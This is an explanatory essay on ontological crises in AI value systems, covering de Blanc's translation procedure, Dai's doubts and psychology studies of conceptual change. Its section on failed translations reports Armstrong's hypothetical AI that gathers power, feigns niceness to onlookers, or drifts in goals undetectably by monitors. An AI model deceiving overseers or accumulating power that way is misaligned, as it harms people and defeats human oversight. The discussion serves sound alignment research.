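# Whether people already resolve ontological crises, and what follows for designing a Friendly AI

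## The question and the two answers to it

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its values refer to kinds of things that its picture of the world no longer contains. The term comes from the theory of artificial intelligence, where Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used it for machines that replace their model of the world and then cannot apply their old goals to the new one. Near the end of the paper he remarked that human beings face the same problem and suggested finding out how they solve it. In December 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and moral philosophy, doubted that they do solve it. If people have a working method for keeping their values when their concepts change, anyone building a machine to serve human values could try to copy it.

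### A robot that can no longer recognise a coin

De Blanc uses "agent" to mean any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal. To choose its actions, an agent needs a world model, an internal model for predicting what will happen, including the results of what it does. Each world model has an ontology, the kinds of things and states it contains. The ontology of everyday life includes tables, coins and dogs, but that of particle physics does not. A utility function represents the agent's goal by giving every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. In symbols this is U: O → ℝ, where O is the set of states that the agent's ontology allows and ℝ is the real numbers. O is the function's domain, and the function has no value outside it, not even zero. People have utility functions only approximately, if at all, but one can still ask what sort of description of a situation their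 values respond to.

Dai gives the example of a robot designed to find and collect spare change around its owner's house. Its world model treats everyday objects as basic items that obey something like high-school physics, and adds a crude psychology for the humans and their pets. The utility function is defined over the states of that model, which is good enough for picking up coins. Then a prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function is written for a list of objects with properties such as shape and colour, but it now receives something more like a list of particles with their positions and velocities. It can't accept this input, so it returns a domain error and the robot crashes.

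The new model has no errors and may well predict better than the old one. The coin is still under the sofa, in the sense that some of the particles make up a coin. But the robot's program doesn't specify which arrangements of particles are coins, and it didn't need to when coins were basic objects in its model.

De Blanc's own example poses the same problem without the prankster. An agent that knows classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not include them. The programmers could prevent this by forbidding the agent to change its ontology, but such an agent would not be very powerful, and people usually build an agent so that it can learn things its makers did not know.

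De Blanc also considered and rejected a way around the problem, which was to define the goal over the agent's inputs alone. The set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world behind them. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, since it always tries to maximise the values arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc objected that builders care about what the agent does to the world, that any reward signal is only a proxy for this, and that the agent may start to manipulate the signal. He thought that humans and other animals rely partly on this kind of reinforcement. The problem therefore remains for any agent that should care about coins or people and not only about its own inputs. It matters especially for Friendly AI, an older name for a very capable AI whose goals are, and remain, good for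 people. A system that starts with the right goals might lose them when it learns better physics.

The word "crisis" can mislead, because de Blanc's use of it doesn't require anyone to feel distress. It means that the agent's goal may have lost its definition, and that the agent must repair it before it can plan. The reference entry on the term at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of reasoning and AI, describes the human case more dramatically, with a believer who loses faith in God, suffers a deep crisis and has to reconstruct a set of preferences. When a reader told Dai that he saw no one in crisis over such things, Dai answered that he had taken the word from de Blanc, and that most people do not have to deal with the problem yet.

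### What de Blanc assumed and Dai doubted

Most of de Blanc's paper concerns a translation procedure for small artificial models. He discusses people only in three sentences of the outlook. He wrote there that humans also confront ontological crises, that "we should find out what cognitive algorithms humans use" to solve them, and that this knowledge may help in building agents that maximise human values. A cognitive algorithm here is a mental procedure definite enough to describe step by step and then program.

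De Blanc's research proposal is modest, but it assumes that people have a general ability to carry their values into new concepts, and that researchers could study and copy it. This report calls that assumption the capacity view. Even if people run into ontological crises, they may not get through them, and those who do may rely on luck, fashion or not thinking about it rather than on any procedure. De Blanc gave no evidence on either point. His three closing sentences are not a worked-out theory, but they do commit him to a claim that could be false.

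One of Dai's readers offered an argument that supports the capacity view. If babies have to learn that objects go on existing when out of sight, as developmental psychologists once held, then learning this changes their world model about as deeply as anything could. Yet it seems implausible that their values break down along the way, so perhaps the brain's machinery for valuing accepts a wide range of world models as input. The reader himself was unsure of the developmental claim. Even if it holds, evolution could have prepared infants for this one change, since every infant goes through it, and the example would then not show that adults can keep their values intact when they learn particle physics.

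Dai came to the subject from decision theory. He had earlier commented on an attempt to formalise timeless decision theory, which says that a rational agent should take account of other agents whose reasoning mirrors its own. The formal version required someone to divide the world beforehand into the agent itself, other agents and "dumb matter". Dai objected that the world does not divide cleanly into these parts, and that a theorist who relies on the division should at least explain how an agent could recognise itself and others in the world. He later noticed that people's everyday models of the world do divide this way, with Self, Other People and various kinds of Dumb Matter as basic entities, just as coins are for the robot.

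This let him see two old puzzles as cases of one problem. The first is selfishness, the subject of *Where do selfish values come from?*, a discussion his 2012 text links to. A human can be selfish by treating the item labelled "self" in their world model differently from everything else. An AI whose model consists of microscopic particles has no such label, so it would have to inherit or learn a detailed description of itself before it could favour itself. The second puzzle is pain. In the everyday model, an amount of pain is attached to a person rather like a tag in a computer file, and human values depend on that tag, which is missing from a list of particle positions.

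Dai hypothesized that when people learn that the world consists of particles, they keep their ontology and values as they were and add some rules of thumb for using the new physics in limited circumstances to improve a prediction. A coin robot that did this would still think in terms of sofas and coins, and would consult particle physics only when it needed to know something like whether a coin will melt near the stove. Dai thought this approach rather clever, because it lets people use modern physics without having to decide exactly which patterns of particle movement constitute pain or oneself. He also thought it would eventually fail. It hardly seems to extend to a future in which people have many copies of themselves running on strange hardware, or merge into group minds with no clear boundaries, because "self" and "other person" would then no longer refer to anything definite, even for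 everyday purposes.

This leads to the open-problem view, which holds that people have no general method for carrying values into new concepts and mostly avoid having to do so, so the problem remains unsolved philosophy. Dai held this view tentatively. He was "not so sure" that people have the algorithms, and he described what they do "as far as I can tell", without experimental evidence. He allowed that no sufficiently principled translation might exist, but closed with the hope that somebody might discover a generic algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other. He and de Blanc both wanted such an algorithm, but they disagreed about whether people already have one.

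Everyday cases are poor evidence for deciding between the two views. One reader told Dai that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made it hard for him to eat them. That is surely true of nearly everyone, and it fits both views equally well. The reader may have translated his liking for apples into atomic terms without noticing, or he may have translated nothing and gone on liking apples. In another exchange, Dai made a related point by asking whether a marble carving of an apple, or a virtual apple, counts as an apple. People can usually say that it doesn't matter what we call it, but not when their values depend on the unclear concept, as with pain. Evidence that could distinguish the two views has to come from cases of that sort.

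### What people do, and what they ought to do

In this dispute, it is easy to confuse the psychological question of what happens to people's values when their concepts change with the question of what ought to happen. Confirming the capacity view would not settle the second question, since people might have a reliable procedure that leads them somewhere bad. Dai observed that evolution is not a particularly benevolent or farsighted designer. There could also be a right answer even if people have no built-in way of reaching it.

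A disagreement between Dai and one of his readers shows why it matters to keep these apart. The reader denied that values ever become undefined when physics changes, arguing that the world causes a person's model and the model produces a value judgement. On this view, the two steps form a single process from world to judgement, so people's values were about the real world all along. Dai asked what the process from world to model could be, since it would have to accept any possible state of the world. The reader replied that people can describe it better as they learn more about brains, and that the feeling of lost meaning comes later, when people look at how they have been judging, dislike some of it, and want to change it but don't know how.

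Dai's question seems harder to answer. Brains have formed models of a fairly narrow range of situations, so a chain that runs through an existing brain gives little guidance about worlds in which minds split and merge. But the reader was right to distinguish restating one's values from deciding whether to keep them, because someone could do the first perfectly and still be at a loss about the second.

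### Four questions for any case

Asking whether a person "resolved an ontological crisis" is too vague to test anything. The following questions are more definite:

1. Did the concepts that carry value change, or only those used for prediction?
2. What happened to the values?
3. Was a general method at work?
4. Do people agree on the outcome, and endorse it on reflection?

Dai himself supplied the material for most of these. A reader had offered his own move from realism to instrumentalism as an example of a crisis successfully handled. On realism, science describes a world that exists independently of observers, while on instrumentalism, theories are tools for predicting observations. Dai was not sure that this counted. He wrote that the key question was whether the man had changed the domain of his utility function, and if so, from what to what, and how he had obtained the new one. This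 is a good test because a case can easily fail it. A person can adopt a startling new theory of reality and still care about the same friends under the same descriptions. Then only the predictive concepts have changed, and the case is not evidence of how anyone translates values.

If the value-carrying concepts did change, the values may have survived in a new form, shrunk, split among several successors, or disappeared. The capacity view requires not only that people end up with workable values, but also that the same procedure appears in different kinds of cases and helps produce those values. Values might also change across generations. Another reader guessed that preferences and ontology develop together in childhood and then become fixed, so older people patch their values while their children acquire different ones that suit the new ontology. A society could come through an ontological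 crisis this way without any individual having translated their values.

The remaining question comes from a reader who asked Dai how he defined "successfully". When told that they are physical systems, people react to the idea of free will in several incompatible ways, and the reader could not see which reaction should count as success. He noted that people tend to pick whichever reaction matches their own. Society splits into camps, and one eventually wins for "whatever sociological reason". Agreement alone is therefore weak evidence of success; people must also still endorse it after thinking about how they reached it. Disagreement is ambiguous too. Another reader pointed out that a huge debate over a problem does not show that the problem is unsolved, since some of the debaters may simply be wrong. But such a debate does count against the idea that people share a method that reliably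 leads them to the same answer.

The choice of examples can bias the answer to whether people already resolve ontological crises. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) complains that descriptions of such crises typically use examples where it seems moderately obvious how people would want to resolve them. An obvious resolution is weak evidence of a general method, because the old and new concepts may be so close that hardly anything needed translating. Hard cases are more informative, and on Dai's account those are the ones people have so far managed to put off.

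### What the designers of an AI need to know

Part of building a Friendly AI is value specification, which means conveying to the system what it should aim at. On the capacity view, this job divides naturally into two parts. The designers convey current human values in human concepts, and they add the method people use to update those values, once psychologists have worked out what it is. The system can then apply that method as it learns new physics.

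On the open-problem view, there is no such method to add. A machine that copied people faithfully would also copy their evasion, keeping everyday concepts for its values and using physics for its predictions. That might work quite well in a world like the present one, but it would work badly in the world of copied and merged minds that Dai described, which a very capable AI could help bring about. The AI's designers would then have to solve the philosophical problem themselves, tie its goal to human concepts in a way that survives its learning better ones, or find a way to leave the problem to later and better judgement.

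A mistake here could be more dangerous than the robot's crash. LessWrong's entry lists an AI losing all ability to understand the world among the harmless outcomes. It describes two more worrying ones. The AI might keep acting on its old preferences after they have stopped fitting its model, which in the worst case could threaten human survival, or it might revise its preferences and begin to behave in very unfriendly ways. Designers might catch such a revision in time to correct it, or they might learn of it only after something had gone wrong.

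## A robot whose corridor is longer than it thought

De Blanc proposed a procedure for carrying a utility function from an old ontology into a new one, and he tried it on artificial worlds small enough to check by hand. In one of them, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four cells. It can try to move one cell left or right, but a move past either end leaves it where it is. Its sensor distinguishes only the left end, the right end and everywhere else, so the second and third cells look the same. The robot's goal is to stand at the right end.

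Then the robot learns that the corridor has five cells, perhaps because walking from one end to the other takes four moves instead of three. Its utility function has numbers for four cells and now needs numbers for five. A person would hardly see a problem here, but the robot has only its two models to go on, and the third cell in one may not be the same place as the third cell in the other.

### Two models and the maps between them

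Both are finite-state models, each with a fixed list of states and tables of probabilities. For each action, a transition matrix gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. An output matrix gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old ontology, O₀, has transition matrices T₀(x) for each action x and output matrix A₀. The new one, O₁, has T₁(x) and A₁. In the corridor, all the entries are 0 or 1 because moves always work and the sensor never errs.

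De Blanc looked for a translation map φ, a function that assigns states of the old ontology to each state of the new one, so that the robot can read off its old values. The map is stochastic, so it may divide a new state among several old ones, with probabilities that add up to 1. The new utility of a state s is then an average of old utilities:

U′(s) = Σ φ(t | s) U(t), summed over the old states t.

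If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, its utility is 0.7 times the utility of the first plus 0.3 times the utility of the second. The map has to run from new states to old ones because U is defined only on old states.

De Blanc set three requirements for the map. It should depend on the structure of the two models, not on the labels given to their states. If the models are isomorphic (identical apart from the labels), the map should pair each state with its counterpart. If they are nearly isomorphic, the map should come close to such a pairing. None of these requirements involves the robot's goal. The robot works out the map before applying it to the goal, which at least stops it from picking the map that makes the goal easiest to reach.

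The requirements give little guidance on how to find the map. De Blanc looked at how well each model can simulate the other. Suppose the robot is in some state of the new model and takes action x. It can work out the result in the new model and translate that, or translate its starting state and work out the result in the old model. With a perfect map, both routes give the same answer. If each column of a matrix holds the probabilities for one starting state, this condition is φT₁(x) = T₀(x)φ. The observations should match as well, so A₀φ should equal A₁. De Blanc imposed the corresponding conditions on a second map ψ, which runs from old states to new ones: ψT₀(x) = T₁(x)ψ and A₁ψ = A₀.

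(The output terms in the paper's printed formula multiply matrices whose dimensions do not fit. The version here follows de Blanc's text, which compares the old model's outputs after translation with the new model's outputs.)

No pair of maps can satisfy all this exactly, since three moves from the left end bring the robot to the right end in one model and not in the other. De Blanc therefore searched for the pair with the smallest total mismatch, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as one of them gives low probability to what the other makes likely. It is asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions can change the result. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a LessWrong discussion from May 2011, one commenter asked why he had chosen this measure and worried that the asymmetry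 might make an AI behave erratically as it moved between ontologies. The question is fair, because a different measure could produce a different map and therefore different values.

The search matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, and the cells next to them with the old second and third cells. The new middle cell has no counterpart, so the map assigns it to the old second or third cell with almost equal probability (0.496 for the third).

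Rounding this to a half makes the mismatch easy to see. Suppose the robot starts in the new second cell and moves right. In the new model it reaches the middle cell, which translates to the old second or third cell with equal probability. But if the robot's position is translated before it moves, it starts in the old second cell, and moving right takes it to the third for certain. The search cannot remove this disagreement, only reduce the total disagreement over all states and actions.

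De Blanc also multiplied the two maps together to see whether a state mapped into the other ontology and back returns to itself. Perfect recovery would give an identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. He described his result as close to that, which is generous, since the middle cell returns to itself with probability only 0.276. (One entry in the first product matrix, printed as 0.137, should be 0.001.) Part of the loss is unavoidable because five cells have to pass through four. The five probabilities of recovery sum to the trace of the product matrix, and the trace is the same if the maps are multiplied in the other order. That product has only four diagonal entries, none larger than 1, so the sum can't exceed 4, whichever maps one chooses.

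### Which goals survive

With the maps in hand, the robot can translate its goal. De Blanc also tried a second one, to stand in the third cell.

| Goal in the old corridor | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand in the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The first goal carries over intact. The robot walks to the fifth cell and stays there, as its makers presumably hoped. The right end has its own observation in both models, so any map that sent it elsewhere would do badly on the output condition. A goal about something the sensor can distinguish will therefore survive under almost any sensible rule for making the map.

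The second goal also produces definite instructions. The robot will go to the fourth cell, though that may not be the right cell. The old third cell was two moves from the left end and one move from the right end. In the longer corridor, the third cell is still two moves from the left end and the fourth is one move from the right end, but no cell is both. De Blanc's search selects the fourth, apparently because a single move to the right then produces the expected observation, while no single move from the new middle cell reaches an end. A rule that preserved the distance from the left end would have selected the third cell, while one that preserved the proportion of the corridor already walked would have selected the fourth, since three quarters is closer than a half to the original two thirds.

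If the makers wanted the robot in the third cell because there is a power socket two steps from the left-hand door, the robot will go to the wrong place. Neither model includes the socket, so a map built only from the models can't recover the reason for the goal.

The 0.496 is also hard to interpret. A robot in the new middle cell may know exactly where it is. The uncertainty is about which old word applies to that cell, and there may be no fact that would settle it. De Blanc's formula treats an unclear concept like an unknown fact, so the 0.496 looks like the value of a gamble in which the robot has about an even chance of being in the right cell. This gives a workable number, but treating the two alike is itself a choice about values.

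So the corridor supports Bayesian Investor's complaint about easy examples only when the robot has the first goal. Changing the goal slightly makes the right resolution much less obvious, even in a world of five cells.

De Blanc presented the procedure as one possible approach and argued for it using examples of this size. It requires a complete list of states for both models, with every transition and output probability. A realistic model of a house has far too many possible states to list. The procedure also matches only whole states, while what the robot wants usually concerns parts of a state, such as the coin under the sofa. A commenter in the same 2011 discussion objected more broadly that choosing and upgrading ontologies involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". The third-cell goal supports this objection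 to some extent, but the explicit algorithm makes it easier to see exactly where the philosophical choice enters.

Later theory has looked for conditions that guarantee a correct translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that predict the same observations but explain them by different latent variables, which are quantities an agent infers rather than sees directly. They prove that, under certain conditions, one agent's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, and that the result tolerates small departures from those conditions. Their setup resembles a new scientific theory that explains familiar observations in new terms. The result doesn't directly cover the corridor, because the robot's two models disagree about what it will see after three steps.

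### Colthurst's staircase

Thomas Colthurst, who introduced himself on LessWrong as an incoming visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an early AI risk research organisation, wrote two objections to de Blanc's method in 2013 and posted them on the forum in 2018. The smaller one is that an agent would rarely need to construct the map, because evidence strong enough to make it adopt a new ontology usually suggests how the old states relate to the new ones. Special relativity, for example, limited the range of possible velocities to the speed of light, but it also gave rules for adding velocities and for working out the effect of an acceleration. This seems right about physics, where a new theory normally has to explain why the old one worked so well. The robot would have this help if it discovered where in the corridor the extra cell was, but if it learned only that the walk takes four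 moves, it would still have to construct a map.

His larger objection is that even a correct map can produce the wrong utility function. He imagined an old world with positions 0 to 9 and a new one with positions 0 to 99, where every ten new positions make up one old position. The old utility was simply the position. Translating it through the map gives 0 for the first ten new positions, 1 for the next ten, and so on. A robot with this function would walk to position 90 and stop, because the last ten positions are all worth 9. But its old goal was to get as far along as possible, and Colthurst thought the robot would want a smooth function such as x/10, which keeps rising up to 99.

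One reader replied that de Blanc's map is stochastic, so the translated utility function need not jump. That's true of the four-cell corridor, where old utilities rising from 0 to 3 become roughly 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. But the reply works better for this example than in general. De Blanc's search blurs states together to match the two models' predictions, and any smoothness in the utilities is a by-product. If the evidence supports a sharp ten-to-one map, the translated utilities jump in steps again.

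Colthurst proposed to choose the new utility function itself by a kind of Bayesian inference. The designer begins with a prior over all possible utility functions, which says how plausible each is as a goal before anyone considers the old one. The agent then picks the most plausible function U′, on condition that its average over all the new states that map to an old state equals that state's old utility. (His smooth x/10 narrowly misses the condition. Its average over the first ten positions is 0.45 when it should be 0. Subtracting 0.45 everywhere repairs this and changes none of the robot's choices.)

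The condition allows many different assignments of utility. If two new cells both correspond to an old cell worth 1, they could be worth 1 each, or 2 and 0. The choice has to come from the prior, which expresses what Colthurst called "meta-preferences", though he admitted that this was only a name. He suggested some that might come from mathematics: nearby states should have similar utilities, utilities should respect any symmetries in what the agent's actions do, and utility functions that a short, fast program can compute should count as more plausible.

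Other meta-preferences have no mathematical source. Suppose a robot is cautious about some resource and prefers a guaranteed amount of it to an even chance of twice as much. Later it discovers a second resource that its makers never thought of. Colthurst said that nothing predetermines whether the robot should be cautious about that one too, and that a designer who hasn't considered the question may be surprised by what the robot does. His method therefore shows what information is missing but doesn't supply it. De Blanc's map has assumptions of the same kind, in its averaging rule and choice of divergence, but they are easier to overlook.

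### An AI that never changes its ontology

De Blanc's robot replaces one model with another. In 2011 a commenter under a post by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, pointed out that some designs would never do this. Suppose the designers give an AI a prior (its starting probabilities for everything it considers possible) and define its utility function over the same possibilities. However much the AI learns, it can only shift probability among them. If the set is rich enough, the AI will model unfamiliar observations using concepts it already has. If not, it will become more and more confused.

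The utility function still applies in both cases, so there is no crisis in de Blanc's sense. A corridor robot of this sort might keep its four cells and conclude that moves sometimes fail. It would then explain its extra step as a failed move, and would have a definite view about when it was in the third cell. As the commenter observed, a utility function that human designers wrote may by then no longer correspond to reality as they intended, and the robot would produce no domain error to alert anyone. This arrangement is close to what Dai suspected people do.

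Armstrong later placed ontological change at the extreme end of a continuum that also includes more ordinary changes, such as arriving somewhere new where things are slightly different. He said in a 2022 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research (episode *18*), that an old concept sometimes extends clearly to the new situation, and sometimes there are several routes or a mixture. The corridor model includes both cases, since the right end extends clearly and the third cell has two possible routes.

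### What a failed translation could do

Armstrong's 2011 post informally classified what might happen if methods like de Blanc's failed. His example was an AI that maximises pleasure over time and then learns from relativity that time passes differently for moving bodies. Depending on how its goal carried over to the new physics, it might accelerate happy people to nearly the speed of light, or forbid them to move.

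The mildest outcome in the typology is that the AI can no longer understand the world. Armstrong thought this very unlikely, because the AI's own observations would have led it to the new ontology. The next is that the utility function gets scrambled so that the AI can't affect it, for instance because utility now depends on microscopic details the AI can't control. Armstrong rated the danger low and expected such an AI to become catatonic, but commenters disagreed. One argued that it would more probably act for the sake of unlikely worlds where it did have influence, or gather resources to find out whether it had any. Another expected parts of the system, such as a program that manages its memory, to continue their own narrow tasks after the overall goal no longer guided them.

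Armstrong rated the danger very high if the AI ended up with an alien utility function that it could affect. It would have reason to gather power and pretend to be nice, though people might notice that its aims were odd. A commenter doubted they would, since even an AI of human ability would see that it should keep onlookers happy. Armstrong gave his highest rating, "maximal", to a utility function that resembles the old one with a lot of noise added, because the change would be hard to detect. He thought the danger was still high with only a little noise, although some precautions built into the original goal might keep working.

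These ratings are one person's judgements and aren't based on a model, but the corridor gives a harmless illustration of the last kind. The robot should be in the third cell but stands in the fourth. Its sensor still reads "neither end", so anyone monitoring it through that sensor sees no sign that the goal has shifted.

The commenter who raised the fixed prior was more hopeful. They thought designers were unlikely to write a prior and a utility function over one shared ontology, and expected that if an AI's values had generalised well to new situations before an ontological crisis, they would probably continue to generalise well during it. That argument is stronger if ontological change lies on a continuum with ordinary novelty. However, it depends on someone having checked that the earlier generalisation was good, and a checker with a coarse sensor couldn't have told the third cell from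 the fourth.

### Nobody has a table of utilities

The corridor example leaves out most of the difficulty people face. The robot starts with four numbers and an exact list of what they apply to. People have no such list for pain or selfishness, and a person who tried to follow de Blanc's method would have to invent the numbers before translating them. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* (2024), the LessWrong writer niplav treats ontological crises as one source of contradictory preferences, which no single utility function can represent. De Blanc's method can't produce such preferences, because an average of old utilities is always a definite number.

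Colthurst made a similar point about himself. He wrote that evolution gave him a serviceable utility function, with components such as eating sugar and fearing spiders, and a brain mostly convinced that the universe is a quantum wave function, but not adequate meta-preferences for getting from one to the other. He then corrected himself, saying that he knew perfectly well how to translate the simple function into the more complicated universe, but something in him kept insisting that the translation was wrong. The corridor robot has no part that could object, so it accepts whatever the formula returns and never has to decide whether to endorse the outcome.

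De Blanc also decided in advance that the robot would replace its old model. A person who learns physics may keep using the older concepts too, and if so, may never have needed a map between the old concepts and the new ones.

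## People who learn science: do new concepts replace old ones?

De Blanc's robot discards its four-cell model as soon as it has the five-cell one. Dai suspected that people keep thinking in everyday objects and consult physics only now and then. He cited no experiments, but psychologists studying conceptual change had already run some that bear on his guess. In conceptual change, a learner comes to think about a subject in different concepts rather than just learning more facts about it.

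Children arrive at school with intuitive theories of matter, life or motion that they have worked out for themselves. A young child typically thinks that air is empty space, and may think that being alive means moving by oneself, so that the sun is alive and a tree isn't. Experiments with adults suggest that the older concept often stays active alongside the scientific one, which psychologists call coexistence. Psychologists had long assumed that science lessons replaced the intuitive theories.

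### Answering against the clock

Given time to think, most adults will say that the earth orbits the sun, so an ordinary exam can't show whether their childhood belief has gone. In *Scientific knowledge suppresses but does not supplant earlier intuitions*, Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) therefore measured speed as well as accuracy. They asked 150 college students to judge 200 statements true or false as quickly as possible. The statements came from fields such as astronomy, evolution, genetics and physiology, in what Scientific American described as an equal and random mix. In half of them, science and intuition agreed, as in "the moon orbits the earth". The other half used the same relations, but science and intuition conflicted, as in "the earth orbits the sun".

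The students were slower and less accurate when science and intuition disagreed. Since "orbits" appears in both statements, hard vocabulary can't explain the difference. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge masks the earlier intuitions without replacing them.

A student might do badly on such a test just by answering "false" to anything that sounds odd, so the test also includes odd statements that are false. In *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, Shtulman and Young (2024) used "air occupies space", which is true but seems false to intuition, alongside "rainbows occupy space", which is false but seems true. They also included easy statements about bricks and numbers for comparison.

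Two experiments tested whether anything would remove the conflict. In the first, 100 undergraduates saw pictures between the statements. Some saw scientific images such as force diagrams, some saw everyday photographs such as barbells, and a third group saw no pictures. Students who saw the scientific images were more accurate than those who saw the everyday ones, but no faster. In the second, 138 undergraduates took the test before and after a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Again, they became more accurate on the counterintuitive statements but no faster.

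Shtulman and Young had predicted that if a lesson bypassed the intuition altogether, people would also answer faster, because they would have no intuition to suppress. On this reading, the students still had two answers in mind after the tutorial but chose the right one more often. But one tutorial can't show what years of practice would do.

### Professors who hesitate over plants

Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009), in *Developmental “Roots” in Mature Biological Knowledge*, tested people with that sort of practice. They showed undergraduates words one at a time, very rapidly, and had them decide whether each named a living thing. The words named animals, plants, still objects such as brooms and boulders, and moving things such as trucks and rivers. The students were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals. Among nonliving things, they had more trouble with natural objects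 than with man-made ones, and more with moving things than with still ones. Children confuse living and nonliving things in similar ways.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with biology professors from Yale and Johns Hopkins, who had taught college biology for about 25 years on average, according to Scientific American's *Don't Know Much Biology*. The gap between plants and animals was smaller for the professors than for the students, but it remained. The professors did not differ from the students on nonliving things.

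Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, studied a different habit of thought, explaining natural things by their purpose. They asked physical scientists to accept or reject explanations such as "the earth has an ozone layer to protect it from UV light", with or without a time limit. In science, the ozone layer has no such purpose. The scientists accepted fewer of these explanations than undergraduates or other adults did, but all three groups accepted more under time pressure. In a second study, the scientists accepted no fewer than humanities scholars did, so their advantage over the other groups seems to come from long education in general rather than from training in physical science.

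Shtulman and Harrington (2016) later found the same pattern when they compared 104 younger adults, aged about 20 on average, with 48 older ones, aged about 65, on statements from ten domains. They concluded that intuitive theories persist more than four decades after people learn the science that contradicts them. The science professors they tested were more accurate than non-scientists, but they too were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements than on the intuitive ones.

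These results count against the idea that the new ontology simply replaces the old one. But they don't fully fit Dai's picture either, because the professors had more than an old ontology with some rules of thumb added. They could use "living thing" as a biologist does across thousands of cases, and they mostly got it right even in a hurry. It looks more as if they had two sets of concepts and did slightly worse when they had to switch between them.

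### What else could cause the delay

A delay of this kind need not come from a surviving childhood theory. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. Presumably few of those people have an intuitive theory that penguins are not birds. They are slower because penguins are unusual examples of birds. Plants may likewise be unusual examples of living things, and a hurried professor may hesitate over "petunia" for that reason alone.

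The word "alive" may also cause some of these errors. Leddon, Waxman and Medin point out that people often use it only for humans and animals, though it technically covers all living things. When they replaced it with less ambiguous wording, children readily grouped plants with humans and other animals. So even the children may have had less to unlearn than psychologists thought, and some adult errors could reflect everyday usage.

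Another problem is that the professors in these studies were often not experts in what the researchers tested. Shtulman and Young note that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may consider whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else does, and that a string theorist may have no special reason to think about ozone. Ozone also really does shield the earth from ultraviolet light, so a reader with only a few seconds to judge the ozone sentence may agree with that part and miss the word "to".

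Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people suppress an intuition. In studies that Shtulman and Young review, people who correctly answered counterintuitive questions showed more activity in regions that neuroscientists associate with detecting errors and holding back responses, such as the anterior cingulate cortex. In one task, the correct answer was that a large object and a small one fall at the same rate. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites later imaging work from 2021 suggesting that the misconception "moving things are alive" remains encoded in the brain long after people have learned the biology. This evidence is indirect, because the same regions also become more active in many other difficult tasks, and researchers can't tell from that activity alone what a person is holding back.

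Research on Alzheimer's patients may be stronger evidence. Shtulman and Young cite studies in which patients who had lost the ability to inhibit responses fell back on intuitive theories even when they had ample time, as one would expect if the old theories had been there all along. But Alzheimer's also damages memory, and people may lose what they learned at school sooner than what they learned at age three.

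None of these rival explanations accounts for all the results. Unusual examples may explain the results for plants, but they don't as easily explain those for the earth and the sun, where adults in a hurry often answer as a child would. Old and new concepts probably coexist in some form, though it is uncertain how much of each delay comes from this.

### How a child gets to seven

The capacity view requires evidence that people can build new concepts by a definite procedure. The best candidate comes from Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist at Harvard. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), she argued that children construct concepts they could not have expressed using their earlier ones. She called this process bootstrapping, and her main example was the concept of number.

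On her account, infants begin with two ways of registering quantity. They can keep track of individual objects, but only three or four at a time. They can also estimate the size of a larger collection, but only roughly, so that they can tell eight dots from sixteen but not from nine. Neither system can represent exactly seven. Children get there in four steps:

1. They memorise "one, two, three, four, five" as they would a nursery rhyme. The words have a fixed order but no meaning as numbers.
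2. They learn what "one" means. A child at this stage who is asked for one toy will hand over one, but will grab a handful if asked for two or five. Some months later the child learns "two", and after that "three" and sometimes "four". Each word goes with a remembered set of that size.
3. They notice that, for the words they understand, moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set.
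4. They extend this to the rest of the list. Whatever number a word stands for, the next word stands for one more.

After the last step, "seven" has an exact meaning, although the child never learned it by looking at sets of seven. The process usually takes more than a year. The memorised list is the important part because it gives the child a structure of symbols before the child knows what they mean. Carey thought that other changes work similarly, including how children come to distinguish weight from density and how James Clerk Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism. If she is right, people have a fairly general method of getting from one set of concepts to a richer one, and researchers can describe it in steps, which is much of what de Blanc hoped for.

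Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected in 2006 that the evidence doesn't determine the fourth step. What a child knows about one, two and three also fits a system in which the numbers eventually start again from the beginning, as hours do on a clock. The objection isn't decisive against Carey's account of what children do, because any generalisation goes beyond its evidence. The robot whose goal was to stand in the third cell had much the same difficulty. Its old concept fitted the short corridor perfectly but didn't determine how to apply it in the longer one.

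A child who continues the number pattern wrongly soon finds out, because adults supply the list of numbers and already use it correctly. Maxwell had no such teachers, but he could check his theory against experiments. It's much less clear what would correct someone who had extended "self" or "pain" wrongly to a new kind of mind. Carey's method also doesn't show what to do with values attached to an old concept when it produces a new one. A child who wanted more biscuits before learning to count presumably still wants more afterwards, and can now say how many.

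### If the map already judges the world

The reader who told Dai that people's values were about the real world all along implied that those values need no translation. Suppose a process m turns a state of the world w into a person's mental map, and a process v turns that map into a value judgement. Then v(m(w)) is a value for the world itself, whether or not the person knows any physics. On this view, the brain has been using a translation map from the start, whereas de Blanc's robot has to work one out.

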